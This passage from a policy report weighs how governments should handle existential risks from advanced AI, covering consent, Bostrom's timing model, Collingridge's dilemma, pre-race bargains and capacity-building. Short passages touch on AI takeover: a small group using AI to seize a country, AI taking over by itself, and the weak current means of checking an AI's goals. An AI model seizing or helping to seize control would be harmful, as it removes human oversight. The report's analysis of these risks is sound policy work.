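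Medical consent is hard to extend to such decisions. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that informed consent includes the right to opt out. If every person on Earth had that right over a global technology, one refusal would stop it, and most technological progress would have been impossible. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for democratic consent from the population as a whole, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Hansson proposed in 2003 that people may be exposed to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but most pedestrians benefit from road transport.

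Both substitutes are weaker than individual consent. A majority can vote to impose a fatal risk on a minority that refused it, and children and future people have no vote. The fairness test also fails if the benefits go mainly to a company's owners.

### How the three approaches differ in practice

The choice between these approaches matters a great deal for licensing but little for cheap measures with broad benefits. The table applies each approach to three proposals, the last of which is an AI system with a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 98 per cent chance of curing most disease.

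| Proposal | Longtermism | Cost-benefit analysis | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens | Fund it | Fund it | Fund it with ordinary legislative approval |
| A sealed refuge for rebuilding civilisation | Fund it generously | Fund it only as far as people will pay for posterity | No objection if the residents are volunteers |
| A licence for the AI system | Refuse while waiting would make it safer | Grant it if the expected benefits are large enough | Refuse until the public has agreed |

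Cost-benefit analysis is a better guide to a prevention budget than to a licence for something that could kill everyone. At $7 million per statistical life, a 2 per cent risk of death costs each American $140,000. Many people might value an end to most disease at more than that, so an agency using this method could approve the licence. But economists derive the $7 million from risks of around one in 10,000, and people probably demand much more per unit of risk when the risk is 200 times greater and their families would die too.

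The three approaches also call for different public bodies. A longtermist would want an agency with long-lasting powers to slow dangerous research. Cost-benefit analysis might need only a budget office with good risk estimates. A duty to obtain consent requires a way to put the decision to the public and a regulator that can block the project until the public has answered.

### Whose values define the risk

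Before an institution can reduce existential risk, someone has to decide what counts as an existential risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the field has built one small group's values into its definition. They call the dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope that technology will improve on human nature, the belief that we should maximise total well-being, and a strong form of longtermism.

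Cremer and Kemp's clearest example is Nick Bostrom's account of existential risk, which includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would nuclear extinction. They doubt that many people would agree. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

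Someone who considers stagnation a catastrophe has a reason to keep developing dangerous technology, and Cremer and Kemp complain that leading authors recommend research on aligned AI more readily than a moratorium. They propose separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of which futures are good. Researchers would state their moral assumptions, the field would recruit people who hold different ones, and public deliberation would help decide which risks are worth taking.

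One reply is that Ord defines existential risk only in terms of humanity's "potential", which leaves open what a good future contains. He wants humanity to reach safety first and then take its time to reflect on its goals. Cremer and Kemp answer that people cannot identify threats to their potential without some idea of what that potential is, and that reaching safety already requires choices between values such as privacy and security. Another reply is that much of the case for action does not depend on the disputed values. Shulman and Thornley's calculation, for example, assumes only that people now alive prefer not to die. Cremer and Kemp also acknowledge that an unpopular moral view can be correct.

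Their objection is strongest for catastrophes without extinction, where people disagree about what would be lost. It barely weakens the case for preventing an engineered pandemic. Separating facts from values also has a drawback, since a body that studied only extinction would leave out permanent dictatorship, as the U.S. definition of existential risk does. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with a list of dystopias that most moral views reject, which would probably include permanent dictatorship but would not settle whether a permanent ban on radical life extension is a catastrophe or a sensible precaution.

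### Democracy and the long term

Public deliberation may produce decisions that are bad for posterity. Voters pay for prevention now, and many will never see the benefit. Gregory and Maheshwari argue that institutional longtermism therefore leads away from democracy, despite Schmidt and Barrett's attempt to reconcile them. In their view, a longtermist institution needs five features:

- voters cannot abolish it;
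- later majorities cannot reverse its decisions;
- its authority comes from expertise;
- it is insulated from popular pressure;
- it puts future people's interests first when they conflict with those of the living.

Democracy requires officials to renew their authority regularly and answer to the people who live under their decisions. It also allows later majorities to change course. Gregory and Maheshwari give the example of a constitutional rule that AI safety protocols may change only with 90 per cent support. Under that rule, a judgement made in 2025 could bind citizens in 2075 even if most of them rejected it. They allow that human survival might justify this, but they want supporters to admit that it weakens democracy.

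A commenter on their essay replied that longtermists might want these features but do not need them. The commenter argued that a policy is still worth having if a simple majority could repeal it, and that a state could devote a tenth of its resources to the long term and leave the rest to ordinary politics. This is a good reply to the claim that the two are incompatible in principle, but in practice voters may repeal such a safeguard in the first recession.

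Authoritarian government is not an obvious improvement. Authoritarian states have poor environmental records. Schmidt and Barrett know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, and it found that democracies do better. This is only a correlation, and democracies also tend to be richer. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments had more emergency powers, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. They also say that fear of an existential threat helped to create the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Schmidt and Barrett warn that a permanent state of emergency could lead to totalitarian lock-in.

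Gregory and Maheshwari's own standard supports some restraints on the present majority, because a law that blocks an irreversible step may keep more choices open for later voters than one that permits it. This argument supports a temporary ban that voters can lift, but it does not justify permanent rule by experts or an unlimited veto for bodies that represent future generations.

### Improving human morality

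The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu propose changing voters' moral psychology. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that this psychology evolved when people lived in small groups and had only simple tools. People care most about those close to them and about the near future, and they feel less responsible for harm they fail to prevent than for harm they cause. These limits matter more now that a few malicious people may be able to kill millions. Electorates are also slow to make sacrifices for strangers. Persson and Savulescu therefore recommend research into moral enhancement, which would use drugs or genetic changes, as well as education, to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In 2008 they had argued that safe enhancements, if developed, should be compulsory, because the people who most needed them would be the least willing to take them.

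The philosopher John Harris objected that virtue has little worth without the freedom to do wrong, and that people improve morally by reasoning and learning. Persson and Savulescu replied that someone with a strong natural sense of justice is no less free than a psychopath. The biology is also discouraging. Some experiments linked the hormone oxytocin, one candidate, to greater trust, but in 2011 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that it led Dutch men to favour their own group over outsiders.

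The proposal for compulsory moral enhancement is circular, because the government choosing and administering the treatment would consist of people who had not yet had it. A corrupt government could call obedience a virtue. The treatment might also lock in one generation's moral mistakes, and it would have to reach nearly everyone, because one untreated person might be enough to release a pathogen.

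### The cost of delay

How long humanity should wait for a dangerous technology to become safer depends heavily on whether future people count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that if they do, even a small gain in safety is worth a very long delay. For example, if a good future would last a billion years at constant value, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years.

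If only people now alive count, waiting is much harder to justify. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent. Suppose that a technology would either save everyone still alive when it arrived or kill them all. A year's delay would then be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The exact threshold is slightly lower, because some of the people who die waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the risk after the delay is 20 per cent, the threshold is about 0.6 points.

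This calculation gives equal weight to saving a child and saving a ninety-year-old, and no weight to anyone born later. It assumes that the technology ends all deaths at once, that no rival launches first, and that no other catastrophe happens during the wait. It also assumes that the delay makes the technology safer, which would not happen if researchers spent the year idle.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does a fuller calculation for people now alive, using years of life. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once therefore beats never launching if

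(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The inequality holds for any risk below about 97 per cent.

Few people propose never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. If the risk starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the delay that maximises life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, 2.5 per cent and 0.07 per cent. A negative result means launching immediately. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the risk halves each year, it is about two and a half years. If it falls by only 1 per cent of its value each year, waiting gains too little and the model favours an immediate launch. A starting risk of 50 per cent, falling by a tenth each year, justifies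 waiting about nine years.

These results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom's 2.5 per cent is the constant rate that gives 40 years of remaining life, but it is more than three times the share of people who die each year. With a rate of 0.75 per cent, the best delay in the eight-month case becomes about eleven years. Eleven years is too long, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but eight months is too short, because the 2.5 per cent rate overstates deaths in the early years. Even an analysis confined to people now alive can therefore support a delay of several years.

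Bostrom's more elaborate models often recommend developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, since researchers would learn most about safety from the finished system. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". An effective treatment for ageing would make longer waits acceptable. He also warns that a pause could come too early, push development into secret military programmes, become a permanent ban, or require controls that lead towards totalitarianism.

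Nick Bostrom says that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. A critic on the forum LessWrong predicted that people would quote the paper in support of accelerating AI development anyway, and objected that it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Someone replied in the paper's defence that it examines one component of a more complex moral view.

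Counting future people does not reduce the acceptable risk to zero, because waiting exposes humanity to other existential dangers. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. If so, developers would tend to launch earlier than is best for everyone, even if they estimated the risk correctly.

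People also differ in what they stand to gain. Bostrom calculates that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, who have more to lose and can wait longer. No single date is best for all of them, so it matters who chooses. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many of them also care about future generations, whom Bostrom's calculation leaves out. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Individual countries could vote on the question, but no existing institution could put it to the whole world.

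## What must be decided early and what can wait

A worldwide vote on superintelligence would need an institution to run it, and governments would probably take years to negotiate one. An institution's lead time is the time from starting to build it until it can act, and a long lead time is a reason to start early. But people who design an institution before the technology exists have to guess what the institution will need to do, and rules based on a wrong guess can be hard to remove.

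### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave this conflict its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Early in a technology's life, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harm to justify it. By the time the harm is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

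Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have altered how people designed and used cars, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today the effects are obvious, but so much else depends on cars that changing them means changing many other things too. Entrenchment is also political, because by the time a technology's harms are clear, companies, workers and customers have an interest in keeping it as it is.

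Collingridge thought that better prediction could not resolve the dilemma, but as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out, he did not consider the dilemma insurmountable. His remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and with little effort, and that the mistake does little damage before they fix it.

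Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that someone who can predict nothing cannot know how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes. He thinks the dilemma is too stark, because with most technologies people know something about the effects before it is too late to act. By 1990, for example, people could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than anyone could have forecast those of petrol cars in 1908. Where people know very little, he recommends developing several alternatives and making sure some are easy to reverse.

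Croy is right that the benefits of flexibility don't always outweigh its drawbacks. But the case for flexibility is unusually strong for existential risk, because nobody can correct a mistake that ends in extinction or lock-in. Designers who can't predict a technology's effects can often still tell which steps would be impossible to undo.

### The pacing problem

Laws also tend to change more slowly than the technologies they govern. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem, which is also the subtitle of Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). The writer Larry Downes says that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018), the policy analyst Adam Thierer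 treats Collingridge's dilemma as in a sense a restatement of the pacing problem.

The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma have different remedies. Faster procedures help with the pacing problem, since a slow legislature can fail even when everyone knows what the law should be. They do not resolve Collingridge's dilemma, because a legislature that could pass laws overnight would still not know which laws to pass. The dilemma calls for better information or for decisions that are easier to reverse.

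California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, shows how quickly a legal definition can become outdated. The bill, which the governor vetoed, would have applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one of the world's best reasoning models, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Had SB 1047 become law, the legislature would have had to pass another bill to change the $100 million threshold.

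An intelligence explosion would make the pacing problem much worse. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the events of the past century happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the government had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have taken a much riskier course. People and institutions would not speed up with the technology. In 2020 the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings, a requirement that better vaccine design could not have shortened.

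### Which risks regulators have handled well

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, tests Collingridge's dilemma against about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. It finds the dilemma real but less disabling than its starkest versions imply. Regulators have done well with three kinds of risk:

- risks that work through familiar mechanisms, even if the technology is new;
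- risks in systems that have precaution built into their equipment and routines, such as nuclear power and aviation;
- risks from scientific research itself, as opposed to the technology that people later deploy.

If a new industrial process releases pollutants that chemists already understand, regulators don't have to wait to see its effects. They have been less successful with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend heavily on how people and politicians respond to an invention, and with broad capabilities that are hard to define.

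Both transitions in this report fall largely on the difficult side. The political danger of radical life extension depends almost entirely on how rulers and voters respond to it. Advanced AI is a broad capability, and misalignment is a new mechanism of harm. Still, some of AI's dangers are familiar. A pathogen designed with AI would spread in much the same ways as other pathogens, so governments can improve ventilation and stockpile masks without knowing which model would be used to design it.

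Even in the favourable record, regulators usually fell behind before they caught up. Millions of dirty cars, for example, were on the road before anyone began cleaning them up. The article counts this as success only where nature can recover from the delay, which by definition excludes existential catastrophes.

More knowledge may not be enough, either. Nobody is sure how many fish a fleet can safely catch, and the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters argued that political pressure leads officials to choose optimistic estimates, so fleets overfish even where the law is meant to prevent it. Developers and governments eager for a technology's benefits could be similarly optimistic when evidence about its dangers is uncertain.

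### Tests for what can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which problems can wait until there is an aligned superintelligence to help solve them. Their reasons for not waiting amount to four tests, which also apply to other transitions after replacing "superintelligence" with "better tools".

1. Does the problem arrive before the tools to solve it?
2. Does a chance to act close early?
3. Is the lead time long?
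4. Does agreement depend on not knowing who will win?

A yes to any one test is a reason to start now, although starting may mean hiring and research instead of a final rule. The table applies the tests to writing safety standards for advanced nanotechnology (machines built on the scale of molecules) and to preventing a small group from using AI to seize control of a country.

| Test | Standards for nanotechnology | Preventing a seizure of power |
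|---|---|---|
| Does it arrive before the tools? | Probably not, since AI is likely to do much of the inventing | Yes, since AI well short of superintelligence might be enough |
| Does a chance to act close early? | No obvious one does | Yes, because the group could then block any remedy |
| Is the lead time long? | Partly, since experts need training | Yes, since laws, elections and appointments take years |
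| Does agreement depend on not knowing who will win? | Not much | Yes, because likely winners will start to resist limits |

MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in it. Their view depends on a forecast that other inventions will come first. If nanotechnology came first, the people who had waited would have neither standards for it nor the tools to write them.

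The danger that a small group will use AI to seize power probably comes earlier than the danger that AI will take over by itself, because AI could seize control more easily with help from people who already held some power. If the group succeeded, any later superintelligence would belong to it. A country therefore has to put its safeguards in place while nearly everyone still agrees that no small group should take over.

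Waiting has drawbacks even when it is sensible. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if AI will soon transform drug discovery, money spent now on searching for drugs without it will make a difference only until the AI arrives. But a later cure won't help people who die before it is found. The argument supports spending less on work that AI will soon do better, but not stopping it.

Precedents can make the second test urgent. The last significant international agreement on the use of outer space has barely changed in almost sixty years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements around 2027. If those last as long, they could determine who owns the resources of other planets after an intelligence explosion, and any mistakes in them could last as long too. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement that nobody should send probes to settle other star systems for now, or without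 widespread approval. Governments would have to agree to this early so that they could leave the harder question of ownership until they had better advice.

Governments can also change the results of these tests. When MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing, British and American officials doing sensitive work could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. Fixing the procurement and secrecy rules would give officials the tools sooner, and might do so before the problem arises. Governments can do this without knowing what the problem will be.

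### Agreeing before anyone has won

Two governments racing to build superintelligence might agree that whoever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. While neither knows who will win, each has a reason to insure itself against losing, but once the race is over, the winner no longer does. The philosopher John Rawls used the phrase "veil of ignorance" for a similar idea, that people choose fairer rules when they do not know what position they will occupy.

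Both rivals could gain by exchanging a gamble on winning everything for a guaranteed share of resources. Suppose each government values a share *s* of the world's future resources at √*s*, so the first tenth matters more than the last. The weaker rival has a 20 per cent chance of winning everything and will otherwise get nothing. It values that gamble at 0.2 × √1 = 0.20, but it values a guaranteed 20 per cent of resources at √0.2, or about 0.45, more than twice as much. The stronger rival values its 80 per cent chance of everything at 0.80 and a guaranteed 80 per cent at about 0.89.

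They could also agree on a different division. The weaker side would accept anything above 4 per cent, because √0.04 = 0.20, and the stronger side anything above 64 per cent. That leaves 32 per cent of all resources to bargain over. In general, if one side's chance of winning is *p*, the two minimum shares are *p*² and (1 − *p*)², and the surplus is

1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

The surplus is half of everything when the odds are even, and it disappears once the winner is known.

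This result depends on how the rivals feel about risk. A government that valued resources in proportion to their amount would be indifferent between the gamble and the guaranteed share, and a ruler who cared only about total domination would prefer the gamble. The rivals must also roughly agree about the odds. If each believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each will demand at least 64 per cent, and together they will demand more than there is to share. Real governments seem quite likely to be overconfident in this way.

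Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) develops the idea with a stronger assumption, that the United States and China each care about the order of magnitude of what they control. In its example, the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. At even odds, each side would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, but a deal could give each of them 5,000. The table shows how the surplus from a deal shrinks under both assumptions as one side becomes more likely to win.

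| Stronger side's chance of winning | Surplus with square-root values | Surplus in Forethought's example |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 18% | 60% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 37% |
| 99% | 2% | 9% |

In Forethought's example, both sides will accept an equal split as long as neither has more than about a 92 per cent chance. Above that, the stronger side will insist on more than half.

Forethought shows that waiting reduces the surplus on average, even when a government is behind and hopes to catch up. Suppose one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and next year's news is equally likely to move this to 80 or 100 per cent. The surplus is now 60 per cent of resources. It would rise to 84 per cent in the first case and fall to zero in the second, so the average is 42 per cent. If the stronger side holds out for better terms, the weaker side can offer it a larger part of today's surplus,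 which leaves both better off than they would expect to be by waiting.

Forethought also considers bargains between individuals. Someone who fears poverty might promise part of any future windfall to someone more comfortable with risk, in return for a guaranteed minimum. Two people could also bet on a moral question and let an AI system they both trust decide who was right.

### Guardrails and broken promises

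People who make deals early give up the chance to learn more first, and keeping that chance is the usual reason for avoiding lock-in. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. People who sell their claims to future resources before an intelligence explosion could make the same mistake, and they might have no wages afterwards to help them recover.

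Forethought proposes several guardrails, mainly for private deals. The law could require people to show that they understand what they are signing. Courts, or a future AI model that both parties had chosen, could cancel agreements that were plainly unwise given what people knew at the time. A cap could stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10 per cent of their eventual claim, and other rules could forbid uses of the resources that harm third parties. Forethought concedes that none of these guardrails is fully reliable and that they would also block some good deals.

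States could limit the period their agreements cover. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because nobody knew how valuable Antarctic resources would be. A deal on AI might cover only resources likely to be useful within twenty years, or only set a procedure, such as holding a convention when AI crosses an agreed threshold. But if both sides know a deal will soon expire, they may race to become stronger before they renegotiate.

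Such a deal would also affect countries that did not sign it. Forethought's basic case for voluntary agreements is that everyone involved gains and nobody else suffers. That is plausible when two people insure each other, but much less so when two governments divide all future resources between themselves while most of humanity lives in other countries.

The obvious objection is that the winner will break its promise. A reader of Forethought's shorter version, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, remarked that powerful parties have often broken earlier agreements. A state that can dominate the world need not fear sanctions or a bad reputation.

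A broken deal does not always leave the loser worse off than no deal. In the square-root example, if the rivals sign and carry on exactly as before, a breach only returns them to the original gamble. The damage comes when one side relies on the deal. Suppose that the weaker side relaxes its efforts, so that a breach would leave it with a 5 per cent chance of winning instead of 20. If the other side keeps its word with probability *q*, the deal is worthwhile for the weaker side only if

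0.45*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) > 0.20,

which requires *q* to be above about 38 per cent. A deal can therefore be worth making even if it will probably fail, but each side has to ask what it would lose by trusting the other.

Forethought suggests some ways to make a breach less likely. The two sides could grow at the same pace, each watching the other and retaliating against small violations, much as the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's nuclear arsenals. They could hand enforcement to AI systems that would punish their own government for cheating. They could build a joint force to uphold the agreement, or merge important functions, as members of the European Union have done, until neither side could easily manage without the other.

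These proposals depend heavily on verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Gradual retaliation fails if one side can prepare a decisive advantage in secret. A rival can trust an AI enforcer only if it can confirm what the enforcer will do, and methods for inspecting an AI system's goals are still poor. Forethought is more hopeful than not that such a deal could work, but is fairly unsure. Agreeing early has clear gains in the model, but the means of enforcement are mostly untested, so research on verification may be the most useful first step.

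### Waiting and learning

For most problems, a government that accepts the need for early action must still choose what to do. Some writers advise it to leave the law mostly alone until it knows more. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that legislators are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Businesses reorganise around a new statute, and people who earn a living from compliance then have a reason to defend it. A mistake in a large market can also spread. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard and spread the use of flame-retardant chemicals that may be toxic.

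Dickinson and Frazier would rely on the common law, the body of principles that judges extend case by case. If an AI system defames someone or a robot injures a bystander, courts can ask familiar questions about defective design and negligence. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures nobody could have predicted. If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier want laws that expire unless renewed, mandatory reviews, and "sunrise clauses", which delay a law until the responsible agency is competent to enforce it. They doubt that American politicians have the patience for either approach.

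In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, Thierer (2022) prefers "soft law", meaning informal standards and collaborative arrangements that people can revise quickly. In his 2018 essay, he complained that advocates of early control rarely explain exactly what they would do, and predicted that society would adapt and "muddle through", as it has before.

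The case for waiting is good where harms are limited and courts can compensate the victims, but weak for existential risks, because compensation requires both the court and the victims to survive. Dickinson and Frazier accept narrow, temporary statutes for new systemic risks, so they disagree with advocates of early preparation less than their title suggests. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), add that declining to act is also a decision, and compare it to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up.

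### Building capacity first

Capacity-building means giving public bodies the staff, information and legal powers to act later, without yet imposing substantive rules. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make it the centre of a strategy for what they call transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They rely on four assumptions:

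1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks it will bring or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity to oversee it will take years.

Given these assumptions, a government should avoid restrictive rules for now and spend heavily on preparation. Winter and Bullock call this strategy "radical" because they would spend almost without limit. They reason that if the stakes are comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution, a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being useless can still be worth the money.

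Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals would cost taxpayers money but burden companies very little. For example, a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have in effect required about five companies to email the government every few months. The government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Winter and Bullock would bring back such reporting, add independent audits, and protect employees who reveal serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. They also want better defences against the theft of AI models, more government testing, and a reserve of private experts officials could call on in an emergency. They would let an agency define which models the law covers, so that it could update a figure like SB 1047's $100 million without a new statute.

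Winter and Bullock illustrate the danger of regulating too early with the Audio Home Recording Act, which the US Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home copying of music. The Act focused on dedicated digital recorders, but people soon began copying music on personal computers instead, which made the law mostly obsolete. They think the government's hands-off treatment of the early internet has aged better. These are two selected examples, and nobody expected a catastrophe in either. The recording law shows that legislators can misjudge where a technology is going, but its failure did little harm.

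The same reasoning applies to less familiar questions, such as possible AI consciousness. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) recommends that countries act now to build the capacity to deal with it, because waiting for proof would be the kind of delay that Collingridge warned about.

Libertarian critics reply that a government given new tools will find reasons to use them. Bullock (2026), in a shorter account of the strategy, concedes that he can't rule out abuse. Winter and Bullock rely on elected officials to supervise the agencies, and they left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could use them to entrench itself. The distinction is sensible, since an office that tests models is much less useful for repression than a power to commandeer companies. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, and a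 reader of Bullock's article argued that it is hard to build up expert staff when the president can dismiss everyone in charge at will.

The fourth assumption also counts against the strategy. If capacity takes years to build and transformative AI arrives sooner, a government that postponed its rules may have neither rules nor capacity.

### Imposing strict rules now

Advocates of early rules want to act while a technology is still easy to change. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach calls this "upstream" management and considers it better than regulating after a technology is entrenched or something major has gone wrong. The strictest form of the precautionary principle would forbid anything that might endanger the public until its developers had proved it safe. The European Union uses a milder version that also considers the costs of regulating.

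Winter and Bullock reject the strict version because it ignores the harm that regulation can do. They note that AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that a ban in democracies would not stop research in authoritarian states. They also think a treaty against the most advanced AI has no realistic chance in the near future. This last point is about politics and does not show that such a treaty would be a bad idea.

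Nuclear power provides evidence for both sides. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, it is one of the successes of built-in precaution. Engineers added several independent layers of safety, and a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the plants. Even Chernobyl, with a projected toll of about 4,000 early deaths from cancer, killed fewer people than pollution from American coal plants did in 2010, when it caused an estimated 13,200 deaths. Winter and Bullock blame excessive regulation for keeping nuclear power expensive and so prolonging the use of dirtier fuels, which they say has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. If both accounts are right, strict rules can prevent accidents and still do more harm than good overall, at least when the accidents are ones humanity could survive.

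### Adaptive regulation

Governments can revise rules after making them, so Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reject the choice between acting now with bad rules and losing control by waiting. They note that when trains were new, officials worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding boilers, which were far more dangerous. A regulator that had kept studying accidents could have corrected its priorities.

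*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) builds on the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's idea that regulation is itself a kind of technology, with benefits and side effects. It recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies. Regulators would make rules on the evidence they have, review the results and revise the rules on a regular schedule. This suits technologies that keep changing and are poorly understood at first.

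Some technologies carry a small chance of an extreme outcome, so the paper recommends that regulators specify such outcomes in advance and work through how each might come about. People also react to rules by evading them or organising against them, so a government should prepare to cope with a danger as well as try to prevent it. For example, a rule against releasing dangerous AI models might push some developers to release them anonymously, so hospitals and power companies would still need defences.

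Adaptive regulation is difficult because, as Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser acknowledge, political agreement is hard to win and institutions tend to resist change, so rules usually persist even when evidence supports changing them. Making laws easier to revise also makes it easier for lobbyists to change them. In late 2025, before the EU's AI Act had fully come into force, the European Commission announced that it would revise the Act. That could be a sign of learning, but the American government had also pressed for looser rules.

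### Comparing the costs

An invented example shows when each response is best. Suppose a technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case an unprepared government would suffer a loss of 100. Building capacity costs 1 and cuts the loss to 40. A strict rule costs 8, mostly in benefits that people go without. It cuts the loss to 30 if it fits the danger, but only to 90 if it was written for the wrong one.

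| Response | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.2 × 100 | 20 |
| Build capacity | 1 + 0.2 × 40 | 9 |
| Strict rule with a 50% chance of fitting | 8 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 90) | 20 |
| Build capacity but fail to use it in time | 1 + 0.2 × 100 | 21 |
| Strict rule with a 90% chance of fitting | 8 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 90) | 15.2 |

If the rule is as likely to fit as not, capacity is by far the cheapest choice. The rule is the best choice if the danger comes too fast for anyone to use the capacity but is familiar enough that a rule would probably fit.

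For cases in between, let *u* be the chance that the government uses its capacity in time and *f* the chance that the rule fits. Capacity costs 21 − 12*u*, and the rule costs 26 − 12*f*. The rule is cheaper only if *f* exceeds *u* by more than about 0.42. A government that is 50 per cent likely to use its capacity in time should therefore choose the rule only if it is more than about 92 per cent sure that the rule fits.

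Higher stakes favour the rule. If every loss were ten times as large and the upfront costs stayed the same, the rule would be better even if its chance of fitting were slightly lower than the chance of the capacity being used in time. This is because the upfront cost of 8 would be small relative to the losses, and the example assumes that even a badly fitting rule does some good. But a bad rule could be worse than none if it drove research into secret military programmes.

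The example also treats the choices as exclusive, but a government can combine them. It could forbid a few irreversible steps whose dangers it understands, such as publishing the weights of a model that gives effective help with making a pandemic virus. For everything else, it could build capacity, because inspectors and test results would later improve the odds that a broader rule fits.

The value of capacity depends most on *u*. Another reader of Bullock's article liked that the strategy separates building the ability to act from deciding when to use it, but thought the decision would be harder. Officials may have good information and full legal powers and still hesitate because the evidence is disputed, the industry is profitable, and the danger, unlike the cost of acting, is uncertain.

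## Thresholds that set off action agreed in advance

Officials are less likely to hesitate if they have already agreed on what will make them act. A trigger is a threshold, defined in advance, that sets off an agreed action when crossed. It is a form of precommitment, which means binding oneself now to an action one may later be tempted to avoid. For example, someone who resolves to see a doctor if a mole grows wider than six millimetres does not have to keep deciding whether it looks worrying.

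### Why a gradual change needs a trigger

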